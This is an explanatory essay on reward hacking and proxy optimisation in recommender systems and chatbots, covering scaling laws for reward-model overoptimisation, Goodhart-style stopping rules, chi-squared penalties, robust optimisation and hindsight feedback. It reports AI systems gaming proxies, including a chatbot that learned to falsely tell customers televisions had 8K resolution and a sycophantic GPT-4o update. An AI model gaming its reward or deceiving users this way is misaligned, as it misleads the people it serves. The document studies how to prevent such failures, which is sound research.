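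The main difficulty is that very few people answer a survey about any given video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats these answers as scarce but high-quality evidence, and trains on them alongside plentiful records of clicks and viewing. Much of the input to Meta's interest model is existing predictions about likes, viewing time and so on. The survey therefore changes what the system infers from engagement data, but can't fully replace that data.

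In the ranking by Bakhshi and colleagues, a video gets a fixed bonus if its predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, and a penalty if that chance is below 38%. Other videos keep their original scores. Bakhshi and colleagues chose these thresholds so that about 80% of the bonuses and 60% of the penalties would be correct. The adjustment is added to the rest of the score, so high enough predicted engagement can still outweigh a penalty.

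A 14-day live test produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (± 0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (± 0.100) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (± 0.11) |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% (± 1.3) |

Sessions rose by about 3 in every 10,000, and the margin of error nearly includes zero. Complaints fell by more, and that result is more certain. The effect on sessions may be so small partly because the earlier predictions used people's real answers, while the live system used estimates for nearly all of them.

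Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish longer-term value to users. The question is also about the company's goal. Someone can honestly answer that they are very likely to return for more videos like this one even if they wish they wouldn't.

### Trying something less popular

A platform may be able to serve its users better without measuring anything new. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a service that shows two items at every visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a share p of users (the fans) and −1 to everyone else, with an average value of zero. Picking neither is also worth zero on average. The value of every option varies randomly, so people don't always choose the same way.

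Engagement is the share of visits on which the user picks something. If 10% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 9 to each of them, and the model's formulas give these results for a single visit:

| Items shown | Engagement, fans | Engagement, others | Benefit, fans | Benefit, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 84% | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | nearly 100% | 76% | 9.00 | 1.41 |

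The niche item makes fans almost five times better off, but their engagement rises by only 16 points because each pick counts once, however much the user benefits. Across all users, showing one popular and one niche item instead of two popular ones lowers engagement from 84% to 78% but raises the average benefit from 1.86 to 2.17. A platform that cared only about engagement on this visit would show two popular items.

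Besbes and colleagues propose that the platform start by showing one niche item and one popular item, then update its estimate of the probability that the user is a fan. If the estimate falls below its starting value, the platform switches to two popular items. At the start, a single visit without picking the niche item is enough to trigger the switch, and this happens to about 91% of non-fans on their first visit. Fans nearly always pick the niche item, so they keep seeing niche items.

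The cost depends on how much the platform values future visits. Its discount factor, δ, is the value of engagement at the next visit relative to engagement now. When fans are very rare, the policy compares with always showing popular items as follows:

| δ | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

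A patient platform gives up almost no engagement, because it loses a little on most users' first visit or two and nothing afterwards. Showing two items also limits the loss during the trial, since anyone who dislikes the niche item can still pick the popular one.

The 53% gain depends on an extreme assumption. The model keeps the average value of niche items at zero by making them worth more to each fan as fans become rarer. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that person, compared with 1 for a popular item. Nearly all of the gain goes to a few people, and everyone else is very slightly worse off.

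The conflict with engagement also disappears if fans are more common. With δ at 0.99, the formulas imply that the proposed policy loses engagement only if fewer than about 0.6% of users are fans. With δ at 0.9, the threshold is about 6%. Above the threshold, the fans' extra engagement more than makes up for the engagement lost in finding them. A platform that judged the policy by a short A/B test could therefore reject it even when it would raise engagement in the long run.

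This policy requires the platform to know how valuable niche items are and how many people like them. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a simpler policy that shows a mix for a fixed number of visits, then offers whichever type the user picked more often. It again raised users' benefit substantially and reduced engagement only a little when few people liked niche items and the platform was patient.

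Like the model by Immorlica and colleagues, this one leaves out the surprise in real clickbait, which disappoints people only after they click. If niche items had misleading headlines, the platform would count clicks from disappointed users as clicks from fans and keep showing those users similar items.

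## Do weaker optimisation or later feedback prevent reward hacking?

A developer can also keep a flawed reward but optimise it less, hoping that the proxy misleads only when a system optimises it too strongly. Or the developer can collect the feedback later, when people know how things turned out.

### How far can a developer push?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a chatbot's answers changes as the chatbot is optimised for a higher proxy score. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

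They optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. They measured how far the result had moved from the original chatbot using the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the two versions give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

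If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. A team that picks the best of a few dozen answers would stop before the decline begins.

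The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Developers who use reinforcement learning often reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at any KL distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

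That work used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

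√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence (log 10). They tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score followed it closely. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), those 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

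All these experiments measure how well a reward model matches its raters. They don't measure the difference between what raters reward and what is good for them, which matters more for thumbs-ups and hearts. In Meta's trial, real hearts rose while the chatbot's helpfulness score fell. A developer who stopped optimising when hearts peaked would have stopped too late, even with more data on hearts.

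### When a tiny change is enough

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a system close to the original can't do much harm, or at least can't raise its score much by doing it. In the lesson trial with the logging fault, one lesson in ten thousand gets a score of 1,000. If the other lessons score 0 on average, a recommender that picks lessons at random averages 0.1. If it switches to faulty lessons 1% of the time and otherwise picks as before, its average rises to 10, but students learn no more. The KL divergence from the original recommender is only about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers.

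Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the original policy makes true quality rise without limit.

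They also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with extremely high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of about 13.

Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors there were not independent of quality, so answers with large errors also tended to be bad. The ten hours of study worked similarly, because the drill that inflated the quiz score took time away from understanding the material.

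A bounded reward, such as a quiz mark or a thumbs-up, rules out the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors. Viewing time is more exposed to it, because somebody may leave a video playing all night. But a bound doesn't prevent all reward hacking, since students can still cram for a quiz marked out of 100.

### Stopping when the hours run out

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It represents each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward function corresponds to a direction through that shape. During optimisation, the point moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then slides along that side.

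If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises along the first stretch of the path. Each time the path hits a side, it has to turn, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

The ten hours of study show this. An hour of drill adds 3 points to the quiz score, and an hour of understanding adds 2 points and 2 units of lasting knowledge. Suppose the program starts from no practice and follows the gradient of the quiz score, adding three hours of drill for every two of understanding. It uses up the ten hours with six of drill and four of understanding, which gives a quiz score of 26 and 8 units of lasting knowledge. From there, it can raise the score only by replacing understanding with drill, until the score reaches 30 and lasting knowledge falls to 0.

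Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

where θ is the largest angle the designers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. The actual angle in this example is about 56° and the vector's length is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6, so the threshold is about 3.0. While the program is filling the hours, it gains 3.6 quiz points per unit of distance. Swapping gains only 0.7, so the rule stops the program as soon as the hours are full. Lasting knowledge stays at 8, which avoids the fall but is well short of the 20 that ten hours of understanding would bring.

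The designers must not underestimate θ. If they had set the limit at 10°, the threshold would have been about 0.6, and the program would have swapped away all the understanding. If their limit is large enough, the rule guarantees that the true reward never falls along the path. If each step also raises the proxy by less than the one before, the rule stops at the best point on the path for the least favourable true reward within that angle. The designers could estimate the angle by measuring the true outcome for some policies, but for a school that again requires the later test.

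Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with a goal square. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the permitted angle might start to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. In the study example, if quiz scores were all that mattered, stopping at 26 would lose 4 points.

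### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues, who define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, use that correlation to decide how far a system may move. Let r be the correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. If the correlation r is 0.8, the proxy has risen by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375. If r is 0.5, this lower bound is negative, so the same change may have done harm.

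This leads to a training method that maximises

proxy reward − λ√χ²

where λ is larger when the correlation is weaker. The method differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways.

√χ² penalises previously rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose a system now spends 20% of its time on something that used to take up 1%. The KL divergence is 0.43 and √χ² is 1.9. If the behaviour used to take up only 0.01% of its time, the KL divergence roughly triples to 1.3, while √χ² rises tenfold to 20.

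It also compares where the policies end up, not only what they do at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked much like the base policy, but its patients' blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A tutor that moved each exercise a little closer to the quiz could likewise end up cramming students for the quiz.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic simulator and four other settings. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In the diabetes simulation it favoured cheaper treatment, and for a chatbot it was a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. A robot that waters tomatoes earned extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. These are the true rewards (in thousands for traffic and diabetes), and higher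 is better:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

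The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy in every test. In the diabetes simulation, it achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have, while the KL penalty on actions achieved none. In the pandemic simulation, even the chi-squared penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which a real developer usually can't do.

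### Preparing for the worst true reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their method maximises

r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With the numbers used above, this is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × √(4 − 2.25) = 0.41, slightly better than the 0.375 that Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees. The table compares the two methods, measured so that the reference policy (the base policy) scores 0:

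| Setting | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The worst cases improved enormously in traffic and the pandemic, but hardly at all for tomatoes. The protection also lowered the true reward somewhat in traffic, the chatbot and tomatoes. All the worst cases are still negative, so the method doesn't rule out harm from reward hacking. For each of these policies, some true reward function fits the assumed correlation and makes the policy worse than doing nothing new.

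A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. Liu and colleagues tested it in two settings, and its worst cases among the rewards that fit this assumption were positive in both (0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic). The worst cases became slightly negative when the true reward included a feature missing from training.

The results depend heavily on the choice of r. In the traffic simulation, the worst-case method earned a true reward of about −750 with r at 0.3 and −733 at 0.4, better than the reference policy's −1,004. At 0.5 it did slightly worse than the reference policy, and at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 it fell to around −1,300 or below. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, those policies hacked the proxy. Liu and colleagues picked 0.3 by comparing worst cases, without using the true reward, which gives developers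 some guidance. It would still be wise to measure the true outcome for at least a few users.

Both sets of experiments used simulations, but Meta's trial offers a rough check on a real product. One version of its chatbot gave hearts a third of the weight that another did. Compared with that other version, it had about a third of the increase in hearts and 28% of the loss in helpfulness, but more than 60% of the increase in goodbyes. Weaker optimisation reduced both side effects in this trial, but the reduction in goodbyes was less than proportional.

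Keeping a model close to an old version also preserves the old version's faults. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it went back to a March version that was itself too sycophantic. A penalty for moving away from that version would have made its sycophancy harder to remove.

### Rating an answer after seeing what happened

A shopper may give a chatbot five stars for recommending a television, then find that the television lacks the feature they wanted. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to fix this with *hindsight simulation*, which shows raters the likely consequences of an answer before they judge it.

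In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who were choosing among three products. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see each product's features. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. It judged the conversation either as soon as the customer had decided (immediate feedback) or after simulating whether the purchase met the customer's needs (hindsight feedback).

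The researchers scored the true outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid 1,000 when the cheapest cost 800 scored 0.8.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true outcome fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With hindsight feedback, both measures rose, and the chatbot told customers that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

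Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

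An A/B test that collected ratings at the end of the conversation would have found the two chatbots practically equal. The participants made imaginary purchases and read prewritten replies, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real shop, but the difference is large enough that its direction probably would carry over.

### What if the simulator is wrong?

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator do less harm than mistakes in a customer's expectations, because the chatbot can't influence what the simulator gets wrong. It can persuade a customer to expect 8K resolution, but it can't change the simulated television as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome.

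The chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever does well in the simulator. Suppose a cheap television breaks within a year in 30% of homes, but the simulator assumes 5%. A chatbot trained on simulated hindsight would recommend the television too often, without lying. The simulated outcome is also a proxy, and averaging does not remove errors that are always in the same direction.

The shopping experiment was an easy case because a list of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. Simulating what a student will remember next month is much harder. The simulated student in *PedagoReLearn* never forgot anything, so a rater who saw that student's results a month later would have no reason to object to cramming.

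### Learning before the final result arrives

Waiting for real consequences instead makes learning slow. A podcast service that judges each recommendation by the next 60 days of listening, and waits for the result before acting again, completes only about six rounds of learning a year.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for recommenders. It cites earlier work on podcast recommendations in which optimising for engagement over 60 days significantly improved the user experience. Most such methods assume there is already enough data to estimate a recommendation's long-term effect, which a new show lacks. The paper's method keeps the 60-day result as the goal but updates its prediction of that result whenever a partial result comes in.

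Suppose listeners tune in to past shows on an average of 10 days out of 60, with a variance of 16 between shows. For a new show, an estimate based only on its strong first week is 16 days, with an error variance of 16. Because the two variances are equal, the past average and the first-week estimate get equal weight, so the prediction becomes 13 days, with a variance of 8. The service can start recommending the show more often after one week.

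If the full results then point to 9 days, with an error variance of only 1, the prediction drops to about 9.4 and the service can recommend the show less. A show with a poor first week can also recover. Its prediction might fall to 8 days, but with a variance of 8 it could easily turn out better than the first show, so it makes sense to keep recommending it to some listeners.

A surrogate index also predicts late results from early ones, but here the service keeps correcting its predictions as the real outcomes arrive. If producers learned to make gripping first episodes for otherwise dull shows, the service would overrate those shows for up to two months before discovering the error. The company whose notification brought users back on day 7 would also have discovered its error, provided it kept using day-60 results in its decisions.

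Sixty days of listening is still a narrow measure, and a show that people play out of habit and later regret could do very well on it. Later feedback works better for a tutoring company, because a test two months after the lessons measures something much closer to what the school wants.
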